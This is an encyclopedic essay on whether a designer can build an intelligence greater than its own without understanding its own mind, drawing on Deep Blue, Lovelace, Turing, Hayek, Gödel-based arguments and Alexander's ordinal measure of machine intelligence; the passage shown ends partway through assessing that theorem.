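# Can humans build an intelligence greater than their own without understanding their own minds?

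## What the question asks

Philosophers, logicians and AI researchers have long asked whether a mind can make another mind more capable than itself. Designers seem able to put into a machine only what they know how to put there, and humans know rather little about how their own minds produce thought. It therefore seems that nobody could write a plan for an intelligence greater than human intelligence. Here, the designer is whoever makes the system, whether one person, a research community or another machine, and the successor is the system the designer makes.

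Chess provided an early example of people building a machine that could outplay them. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue played six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, winning the first but losing the match 4–2. Three weeks later, as John Horgan reports in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a publicist suggested that the engineers explain some of the moves from the game their machine had won. Murray Campbell, the best player on the team, said this was hard because the moves came from a search through about 20 billion possibilities. Asked whether any of them had ever beaten the machine, Joseph Hoane, a programmer, could remember only one win, by Campbell against its predecessor, and added that any cheap commercial program could thrash Hoane himself. Campbell told Dag Spicer (2006), in *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, that he had played at expert level, one step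 below master, and had once won the championship of Alberta. Deep Blue went on to beat Kasparov in a match in 1997.

Deep Blue's builders had made a machine that outplayed them, but they could not explain in any detail why it moved as it did. They also had no theory of how strong human players think. Hoane told Horgan that techniques meant to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably". Deep Blue could only play chess, so the larger question remains open, but the case helps distinguish three ideas in it: conceiving, building and exceeding.

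### Conceiving of a greater intelligence

A person might conceive of a greater intelligence by defining it, by describing how it works, or by predicting what it will do.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Wikipedia quotes his later version, now the usual one, in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both versions concern only performance. Bostrom leaves open whether the intellect runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it has any experiences. One can understand the definition without knowing how to build such an intellect, just as one can define a cure for a disease without having one. Sloss and Fezer (2025),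 in *Intelligence Primer*, make the same observation about intelligence in general. They note that what intelligence does is easier to describe than how it does it, and that researchers who try to explain how it works are themselves examples of what they are studying.

Deep Blue's engineers could describe how it worked. The program tried every legal move, every reply and every reply to that, to a depth of about twelve half-moves and further along some lines. It scored the positions it reached and worked back to the move with the best guaranteed result. The engineers could not run this search in their heads. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, at least in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could say exactly where Deep Blue would move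 could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

A reader of that entry objects that people could work through the program with pencil and paper and get every move right. That is true, but searching 20 billion positions at one per second would take more than six hundred years. The objection shows that the barrier in this case is speed and patience, which raises the question of whether a machine that is merely faster is more intelligent. Bostrom counts an intellect that does only what humans do, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book.

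People can know a good deal about a player even when they can't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The spectator would take a surprising move as bad news for the opponent if Deep Blue made it, but as a probable blunder if RandomBlue did. A designer can thus have good reason to be confident about where a successor will end up, but almost no reason to be confident about the steps it will take.

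### Building one

"Build" has two senses, and the common-sense doubt is much stronger against the first, in which a designer specifies every part of the successor's competence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine Deep Blue's programmers typing in what they thought was a good move for each position. There are far too many positions for that, but even if the programmers had managed it, the machine would have played no better than they did. Bostrom's 1998 example of this approach is CYC, a giant store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had spent over a decade entering by hand.

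The other way is to set up a process that finds the parts. Deep Blue did this in part, since people wrote the procedure and the procedure found the moves. Machine learning goes further, because an earlier process also finds the procedure that does the final work. The designers may then understand that earlier process without understanding the procedure it finds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage program turns away black applicants although nobody told it their race. They write that if the program is a complicated neural network, it may prove nearly impossible to understand why.

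### Exceeding whom, and at what

A system can exceed humans at one task, at most tasks, or at everything humanity can do by pooling its efforts. Deep Blue exceeded humans only at chess; Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that it could not even play checkers. For that reason, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, does not consider it a superintelligence, and he adds that even at chess it was not vastly better than the best humans. Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain from subhuman up to optimal, where nothing could do better. In *Superintelligent*, he defines a superintelligence as a system that is, in every domain, either far above all humans or optimal. The definition allows for optimal performance because in some games, like tic-tac-toe, no intellect can beat a careful child.

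The definition does not require a superintelligence to exceed all of humanity together. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence would do research much better than any human, and "possibly" better than all humans combined. He did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, because it is too loosely joined to be one intellect (nobody can have a conversation with it) and does worse than individual people in many fields. His 2014 book does allow for a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects.

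It also matters who counts as the designer. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, described the match to Horgan as "one person using a brain versus many people using a tool". Hoane estimated that the team had spent about 25 years on chess in total, compared with Kasparov's 28. The team was also part of a wider community that, according to Campbell, traded ideas at yearly computer-chess contests. It is not very paradoxical for such a group to make something that outplays each of its members. It would be much stranger for a research community to make something that outdid the whole community, and this is the version of the puzzle with the most at stake.

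### How well people understand their own minds

In this question, self-understanding means knowing how one's own mind produces its abilities. Plenty of evidence suggests that people have these abilities while knowing little about how their minds produce them.

The best-known experiments are in Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, the psychologists laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When asked directly, almost everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes. They also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be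 wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the people's reports.

Their strongest conclusion, that people have little or no direct access to such processes, now looks overstated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. People also described their own choices better than observers who had seen the same choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring the answer from their behaviour. Their reports of the mental shortcuts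 they had used matched models of their choices much less closely. And someone who knows that the kitchen mattered more to them than the traffic still doesn't know how their brain weighed the two, which a designer would need to know to copy the ability.

Skills make the gap plainer. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) pointed out that people ride bicycles with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. They also recognise faces at a glance without being able to say which features they recognise them by. The British police of his day needed a file of 550 facial characteristics to help witnesses piece together a rough likeness. Psychology and neuroscience can find things that introspection misses, and Polanyi accepts that someone may later work out how cyclists stay upright, but he notes that people could ride before anyone had done so. Teachers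 can likewise pass on skills they cannot fully define, he says, because pupils discover by trying what the teacher was unable to tell them.

### Some technical ideas

Several of the arguments depend on four ideas from logic and computing.

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a clerk who doesn't understand the subject could check it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Logicians use formal systems to model an idealised reasoner who knows everything the system proves.

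A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a minimal imaginary computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". Given enough time, it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can read the description of any other from its tape and imitate it, so a machine with a small table can run a program far more elaborate than itself.

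The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a million alternating 0s and 1s, K(x) is tiny, because the program "print 01 half a million times" produces them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its K(x) is close to a million bits. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object. K(x) ignores running time, so it can be a poor guide to ability. A short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but it would take too long to run to be of any practical use.

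Engineers make today's neural networks by training them with gradient descent. A network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them automatically to improve a score. Suppose a toy network has one parameter, w, and should turn the input 2 into the output 6. It outputs 2w, and its error is (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the error is 16 and its slope is −16, so the error falls as w rises. Each training step subtracts a small fraction of the slope from w. If that fraction is one tenth, the first step raises w to 2.6 and reduces the error to 0.64. The second step raises w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The right value is obvious in advance here, but a large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody could write down the right values for them. Engineers choose the formula's layout, the data and the score, and gradient descent finds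 the parameter values. Bostrom thought in 1998 that backpropagation, the standard method for computing the slopes, scaled badly beyond a few thousand artificial neurons, but it has since been used to train far larger networks.

### Four answers

People who have thought about the question tend towards one of four positions:

1. No maker can surpass itself, because whatever ability the successor has must already have been in the designer.
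2. Selection, which generates many candidates and keeps those that pass a test, and learning can produce abilities that the designer neither has nor understands.
3. Humans must first understand their own cognition, because nobody can engineer a general intelligence without a theory of how the one known example works.
4. Smarter humans are a likelier route to greater intelligence than machines are, through means such as the genetic selection, drugs and better education that Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, lists among the ways to enhance biological brains.

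## The view that a maker cannot surpass itself

Most things people make can do less than their makers. Kevin Kelly, in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his website The Technium, observes that puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce. He thinks such cases have led people to picture creation as leakage, with some of the maker's genius lost in the making. But he also gives counterexamples, such as a schoolchild's calculator, which is thousands of times better at arithmetic than the child will ever be. The general rule that a maker cannot surpass itself is therefore false, and anyone who wants to keep it for minds needs an argument that the calculator doesn't refute.

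### Effects and their causes

René Descartes offered a general argument in the third of his *Meditations* (1641). He held that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself, because any extra reality in the effect would have come from nothing. He applied this to ideas as well as objects, and concluded that a finite mind could not have produced the idea of an infinite God unaided. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he says that someone who has an idea of a very intricate machine must have seen such a machine, studied mechanics thoroughly, or had enough ingenuity to invent it. By the same reasoning, if people built an intelligence greater than its designer's, the extra intelligence would have to come from something other than the designer.

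Descartes's principle doesn't support that last step. When Thomas Hobbes asked how reality could come in degrees, Descartes answered that a thing has more reality than its properties, and that an infinite being has more than any finite one. A human mind and a far more intelligent one are both finite, so they have the same degree of reality, and the principle allows either to cause the other. To rule out a superintelligence, one would have to replace "reality" with "intelligence" in the principle. But abilities can come from arranging parts that lack them, as when a calculator does long division using switches that can't do it individually.

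The principle also concerns the total cause, of which a designer is only part. Some of Descartes's critics objected that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, none of which is alive. He replied that animals either have nothing that lifeless matter lacks, or get whatever it lacks from some further cause. Anyone who builds a machine can give the same reply. Deep Blue's processors could search 20 billion positions, which its programmers couldn't do themselves. Once processors, data, and trial and error count as causes, the principle no longer limits what a designer of modest ability can make.

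### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace made a narrower claim in the 1840s, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If a machine gets its abilities only from orders, and its designers can give only the orders they know how to give, it would seem unable to do anything its designers don't know how to order.

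Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines of her day, and that nothing she knew ruled out a machine that could learn. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer that can think for itself.

He then took up two variants of the objection. He answered the claim that machines never do anything new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of something they were taught. He answered the claim that machines never surprise people by saying that they surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He blamed this second claim on the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all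 its consequences at once. Programmers may know the rules they have written without knowing what follows from them.

A thesis on machine learning, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), illustrates the point with Einstein's equations of general relativity, which implied that the universe could not stay still. Einstein didn't believe this, and in 1917 he added a term to hold the universe in place. Astronomers later found that the universe is expanding, so his original equations had contained a truth that he denied. The thesis presents this as a parable about AI and says that it proves nothing. It also says that its own AI systems merely outworked human researchers by trying more things.

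Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, since the moves of RandomBlue, which plays at random, would surprise a spectator as often as Deep Blue's. Deep Blue is evidence against Lovelace's view because its surprising moves were good, and none of its programmers would have known how to order it to make each one.

Turing's more ambitious answer was to write a fairly simple program, something like the mind of a child, and teach it, rather than write the whole program by hand. He doubted that a machine would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need about fifty years to fill that, even if they threw nothing away. He compared most human minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which the disturbance from each incoming neutron soon dies away. He compared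 a few minds to a pile above critical size, because one idea can set off a whole theory in them, and he asked whether a machine could be like that too. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one child machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman restates the objection for machines that learn. He wrote it a month after the news that an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Clay Institute problem about the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that AI can find proofs that defeated generations of mathematicians, but doubts that it can invent new concepts, because it only gets better at objectives that people supply. He illustrates the difference with an example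 from algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher, but Évariste Galois transformed the subject by explaining why, in terms of the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?", meaning the slope that a training process could follow from one to the other.

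This is a much smaller claim than Lovelace's, since a proof that no mathematician could find is already something nobody knew how to order. Nobody can write down an objective whose pursuit would lead to general relativity, but Einstein found the theory without being given one. Klainerman's question is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts that machines will soon take over invention, but it doesn't show that they can't.

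### A brain explaining itself

Lovelace was concerned with what designers can tell a machine. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that there is a limit to what they can know about their own minds in the first place. Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), presents the brain as an apparatus that classifies the impulses reaching it. To explain something, on his account, is to build a model of it in the brain out of elements that the brain can already classify. The closing chapter contains an argument that a brain can never fully explain itself:

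1. The complexity of an object is the number of classes to which it belongs, or in other words the number of ways in which it can differ from other objects.
2. The complexity of a classifying apparatus is the number of classes to which it can respond differently.
3. The second number must be larger than the first. Any one object has only one length, but a machine that sorts objects by length needs a different response for each of many lengths. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, the machine must tell apart 1,024 combinations.
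4. Building a model means classifying many elements at once, in all the arrangements they might take, so it demands an apparatus that is more complex still.
5. An apparatus can therefore fully explain only what is less complex than itself, and no brain can fully explain a brain.

Hayek thought people could still achieve what he called an "explanation of the principle", which covers the features all things of a kind share but not the details of any particular one. Most people understand clockwork this way. They know roughly how gears can turn a pair of hands at constant speeds, but they couldn't build a clock or work out exactly how fast a given one will run. A physicist can also know how waves form and travel without ever being able to predict the shape of a particular wave in the middle of the ocean.

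Hayek's argument depends on comparing two different measures of complexity. Suppose a sorting machine has a sensor and a lamp for each of ten properties. It can give 1,024 different responses, so by Hayek's measures it is about a hundred times as complex as the objects it sorts. But it has only twenty parts, and an eleventh property would add only two more. Counting responses therefore doesn't show that nothing can hold a complete description of itself. Logicians have proved exact results on that question. Hayek also argues that a full picture of the mind would have to include a picture of that picture, and so on without end. This argument is more persuasive if the picture has to follow every impulse in the brain as it happens, since drawing the picture creates new impulses to follow.

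Hayek didn't think the limit he claimed for explanation also limited what people could build. He wrote that it applies only when the brain itself has to do the explaining. He allowed that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that fully reproduced what the brain does and predicted how the brain would act. He saw no contradiction in this, because calculating machines already solved problems that nobody had solved before, and their builders knew in advance only that the answers would satisfy certain conditions.

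Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces the argument to a 1943 essay in which Hayek attacked psychologists and philosophers who wanted to replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with descriptions of physical events. According to Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt valued Hayek's book in 1958 as a suggestion of what to look for and investigate. Rosenblatt was then introducing the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples.

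Hayek accepted that someone can understand the principle of a steam engine and be unable to build one, so he did not claim that knowing the principle is always enough. A designer may need more than the principle but still much less than a full explanation, and Hayek's argument leaves open how much more.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the missing detail can never be obtained. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) starts from the premise that a computer can only run mathematical models. A machine as intelligent as a human would therefore need an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence. But the human organism is what they call a complex system. It constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts depend on one another, and its behaviour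 changes with context and over time. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no machine will ever equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

A more recent paper by Landgrebe and Smith (2026), *Why machines will still not rule the world*, relies mainly on a property called non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over all the possible runs. They borrow a simple example where the two differ, a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. Averaged over a large crowd, money grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake, and in the long run almost every player's money shrinks towards nothing. Real complex systems, they say, are much less regular than this. Machine learning fits a model to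 past data on the assumption that future data will come from the same source, and if the source keeps changing, good results in training don't guarantee good results on new data.

The most detailed reply is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) by William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university. Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot". Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no future discovery will change that. Landgrebe and Smith also say "cannot", but they show at most that no mathematics known today can fully model a complex system. Smith said in a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We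 are not holding our breath." Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs a complete model. He distinguishes emulating a brain, which means copying how it works, from simulating one, which means getting the same results by any method. AI researchers mostly want the results. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we still don't understand feathers but can fly. He compares the argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. People also get by on very incomplete models of the world. They misunderstand puns and crash cars, and a self-driving car needs only to be as safe as they are.

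In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that the brain is wholly physical and that partial models of complex systems, such as large language models, can run on computers. They argue only that nobody could ever obtain the brain's equations or measure the starting state of its some 10²⁶ particles, not that its workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They also accept that AI models continue to improve on tests that keep the answers out of the training data, though more modestly.

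Landgrebe and Smith still deny that a partial model could cope with situations unlike any in its training. Yet they also say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. Nobody has written down the brain's equations, so on their own account a physical system can deal with a changing world without anyone having modelled that system. They reply that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run a model. But training can produce models that nobody wrote, and they describe language models as huge implicit models produced by optimisation. Their case therefore rests on a prediction that training will never find a good enough model. That may be true, but the lack of a guarantee that a model will cope with new situations doesn't establish it, since people have no such guarantee either.

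### The frog and the chimpanzee

Kelly reaches a similar doubt without a theory of complexity. A frog, he writes, could not invent a mind greater than its own, or even a program that would guide a frog-like head to catch flies. A chimpanzee probably couldn't invent a greater mind either. Making one must therefore require some minimum level of intelligence, and people assume "with much hubris and without any proof" that humanity as a whole is above it. Being able to vaguely imagine a greater mind doesn't mean that people can make one. Perhaps humans are as unable to do so as chimpanzees are, and differ only in being able to imagine it.

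Kelly called the evidence of his day "negative and bleak". He saw a long list of expensive failures in AI and one promising result, Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov. He discounted even that, arguing that Kasparov lost the second game largely because a brilliant move had convinced him that a human was secretly helping the machine. Kelly accepted that lesser things can produce greater ones, since evolution had done it for four billion years, but he called the belief that every possible mind can come from ours an act of faith.

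His logic holds up better than his evidence. The frog example makes it plausible that there is a required level of intelligence, and nobody has proved that humans are above it. But the example doesn't show where that level lies, and a frog is a poor comparison for people because it can't make a machine of any kind, whereas people have made many that outdo them at particular tasks. Even Klainerman, who doubts that general machine intelligence is close, expects machines to beat people at more and more of the tasks traditionally used to measure intelligence. The record is no longer bleak, though it doesn't show that humans can make a mind greater than their own in every respect.

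### Does making require comprehending?

Most of these arguments need the same premise, which is easiest to see if one writes the reasoning out:

1. A designer can make a mind only by comprehending how that mind works.
2. No designer can comprehend how a mind greater than its own works.
3. So no designer can make a mind greater than its own.

Descartes held that someone who has the idea of a machine needs enough knowledge of mechanics, or enough ingenuity, to account for everything in the machine. Lovelace held that programmers must know how to order whatever the Analytical Engine does, and Landgrebe and Smith that engineers must have an adequate model of intelligence before a computer can have any. Hayek rejected the claim that makers must understand what they make, though he argued for something close to the claim that a mind cannot understand itself.

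The first step is plausible for a designer who specifies every part, as when programmers type in a chess move for every position. A designer who sets up a process that finds the parts still has to comprehend how to run the process and how to tell whether its products are any good. A frog can't do even that, which is why it seems incapable of inventing anything. But a person might comprehend the process and be able to test the results without comprehending the mind it produces. To rule that out, these arguments would have to show that any process capable of producing a greater mind is beyond human comprehension, or that people could never recognise its successes, and none of them does.

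## What logic proves about machines that know their own design

Hayek's argument that no brain can fully explain itself depended on a loose measure of complexity. Logicians have studied a more precise version of the problem. They replace the brain with a machine that starts from axioms and lists their consequences forever, and they ask what it could know about its own program, or about the program of a machine it builds. The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought the answers meant that no machine could equal a human mind. More recently, the logician Samuel Alexander has argued that a designer who knows its successor's program, and knows that the successor believes nothing false, must be more intelligent than the successor.

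### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems that include basic arithmetic. Let F be any such system. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers, which F can express. He then wrote a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure that F can carry out. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it never proves G, and G is true.

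The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F can't do. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines. Every theorem-proving machine corresponds to a formal system, so every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a sentence G that it can't prove. A person can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. If they are right, nobody will ever program a computer to surpass people in every domain, because people will always be able to recognize some truth of arithmetic that the computer can't prove.

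Gödel's argument shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) compares Lucas with an imagined machine called Maud. Both can derive "if Maud is consistent, then G", but neither can derive G from Maud's axioms. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that Maud is consistent.

It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of a system that combines Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms of arithmetic, with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018 and could not have learned by reflecting on Gödel's theorem. A commenter under *Incompleteness ex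 machina*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, adds that when nobody has proved a system consistent, human mathematicians are no more certain of its consistency than machines would be.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. He held that either no machine can produce exactly the mathematics that people could in principle prove, or some truths of arithmetic are beyond any human proof. Suppose that some machine produces exactly what people can prove, and that people prove only truths. The machine is then consistent, so there is a truth of arithmetic it cannot produce, and people cannot prove that truth either. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he had proved it. Koellner shows that Gödel's either-or claim can be proved from plausible axioms about proof and truth.

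### A machine that can't tell which machine it is

Benacerraf tried to build the best version of Lucas's argument he could. It needs three assumptions about a person and a machine whose program the person can read:

1. The person can prove that the machine is capable of basic arithmetic.
2. The person can prove that they could themselves prove everything the machine proves.
3. The machine can prove everything the person can.

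These assumptions lead to a contradiction. The person proves only truths, so by the second assumption they can prove that the machine is consistent. By the third, the machine can prove this too. But a machine that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it proves falsehoods, which the person cannot do.

Lucas rejects the third assumption, that the machine matches the mind. Benacerraf points out that the contradiction shows only that the three assumptions can't all be true. A person may be a machine whose program is too complicated for them ever to identify. In that case, he says, their own nature prevents them from obeying the ancient command to know themselves. Someone who heard him explain the result concluded that psychology was impossible. Benacerraf declined to take sides, but that conclusion goes much too far. The argument rules out certifying a complete program for one's own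 mathematical ability, but not finding out how memory works or how a child learns to count.

Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that it is empty to tell people they are machines and then refuse to say which. Once somebody names a machine, Lucas can ask them whether it is consistent. If the answer is no, the machine is a hopeless model of a mind. If the answer is yes, Lucas can assert G, which the machine can't prove. He also accused Benacerraf of holding that some machine matches him while knowing a refutation for each machine.

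But Lucas gets the crucial fact from his opponent. A machine given the same fact could add it to its axioms and prove its old G too. It would then have a new G that it couldn't prove, but Lucas hasn't shown that he isn't in the same position.

As Koellner explains, the logician William Reinhardt proved that adding "the idealised human mind is a Turing machine" to the axioms about proof and truth produces no contradiction, so no argument from those axioms can refute the claim. The axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and Penrose assume. Penrose published a different argument in 1994, which needs a more powerful notion of truth, and Koellner treats it separately.

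### Code and truthfulness

Reinhardt also proved a sharper result about what a machine can know. In this branch of logic, a machine's code is a program that produces an endless list of statements, and the machine "knows" a statement if it is on the list. Some statements are about arithmetic, and others are about the machine's own knowledge, such as "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". The machine is truthful if every statement on the list is true.

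Reinhardt's theorem is that a truthful machine with a basic command of logic and arithmetic can't know both its code and its truthfulness. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Let the machine's code be e. Gödel's technique provides a sentence S that is true exactly when e never lists S.
2. If the machine knows its code, it knows that "I know S" means the same as "e lists S". So S is true exactly when the machine doesn't know S.
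3. Suppose S is false. Then the machine knows S, and since it knows only truths, S is true. That is impossible, so S must be true.
4. A machine that knows it is truthful can go through these steps itself, and so it comes to know S.
5. But then e lists S, which makes S false, and this is a contradiction.

Only the fourth step requires the machine to know its own truthfulness, and without that knowledge the contradiction disappears. In *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), Alexander uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own text, to construct a machine that knows exactly which program it is. Everything this machine knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

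A machine can also keep its knowledge that it is truthful and give up some knowledge of its code. Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some Turing machine, provided it doesn't know which. Carlson's proof uses advanced results about infinite ordinals. Alexander (2013) later proved a weaker version by elementary means in *Fast-collapsing theories*. Just as people can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one, a mind might know that it is some machine without knowing which one. Koellner thinks that confusion about this distinction probably misled Lucas and Penrose.

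Hayek was wrong on one point, because these results show that a program can contain a complete and accurate description of itself. But it can't also have a guarantee that all its beliefs are true. People don't need such a guarantee to build machines, since they already build them despite having many false beliefs.

### Why a designer might have to be smarter

Reinhardt's theorem is about a machine that examines itself. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) applies similar reasoning to a machine that examines its successor.

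His measure of intelligence uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ordinals continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω · 2, and much later ω². They go up without end, but any sequence in which each ordinal is smaller than the one before it must stop after finitely many steps.

Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that stops at once and prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. In general, a program that prints only ordinal programs is itself an ordinal program, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs.

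Alexander defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent knows an ordinal program. He chose this measure because he thinks getting further up the ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and generalisation. Someone who has written the programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3 could keep writing them one at a time, or notice the pattern and write a single loop that gets to ω · 2. He conjectures that each leap of this kind takes more intelligence than the last. He accepts that no single scale can capture all of intelligence, and compares his measure to an IQ test.

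Alexander says that one agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. His main theorem is that an agent is more intelligent than any agent it totally endorses, provided that both know the general rule about ordinal programs.

For example, suppose that a successor recognises programs for all the finite ordinals and nothing higher, so its intelligence is ω. The designer knows the successor's code, so it can write a program that runs the successor and prints every ordinal program the successor recognises. This new program stands for ω. The designer also knows that the successor makes no mistakes, so it knows that the new program prints only ordinal programs and, by the general rule, is itself an ordinal program. The designer therefore recognises a program for ω, which the successor doesn't, and the designer's intelligence is at least ω +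 1.

The general proof has the same steps:

1. The designer knows the successor's code, so it knows a program P that prints exactly the programs the successor knows to be ordinal programs.
2. The designer knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is an ordinal program.
3. By the general rule, the designer knows that P is an ordinal program.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal the successor recognises. By definition, that is the successor's intelligence.
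5. The designer's intelligence must be greater than any ordinal it recognises, so it is greater than the successor's.

Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, there can be no endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next. This holds even if one rejects Alexander's measure of intelligence, because the statement doesn't mention it. It also follows that no agent totally endorses itself, which restates Reinhardt's theorem.

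Alexander applies his results to recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a successor that is better at building successors. He argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the other's code, and that a machine that wants an intelligent successor will make sure the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses the successor and must be more intelligent than it. On these assumptions, not even one machine could design its superior. Alexander says his results make an intelligence explosion less certain but don't entirely rule it out.

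### How much the theorem rules out

The proof is sound, but Alexander's agents are very unlike real designers because they have unlimited time to think and no other tasks. To apply his measure to a real system, Alexander imagines telling it to state every fact it knows in a certain formal language and then cutting off all its senses. The measure does not depend on how long the system takes, so a successor that proves in a second what its designer would need a million years to prove scores no higher for its speed.

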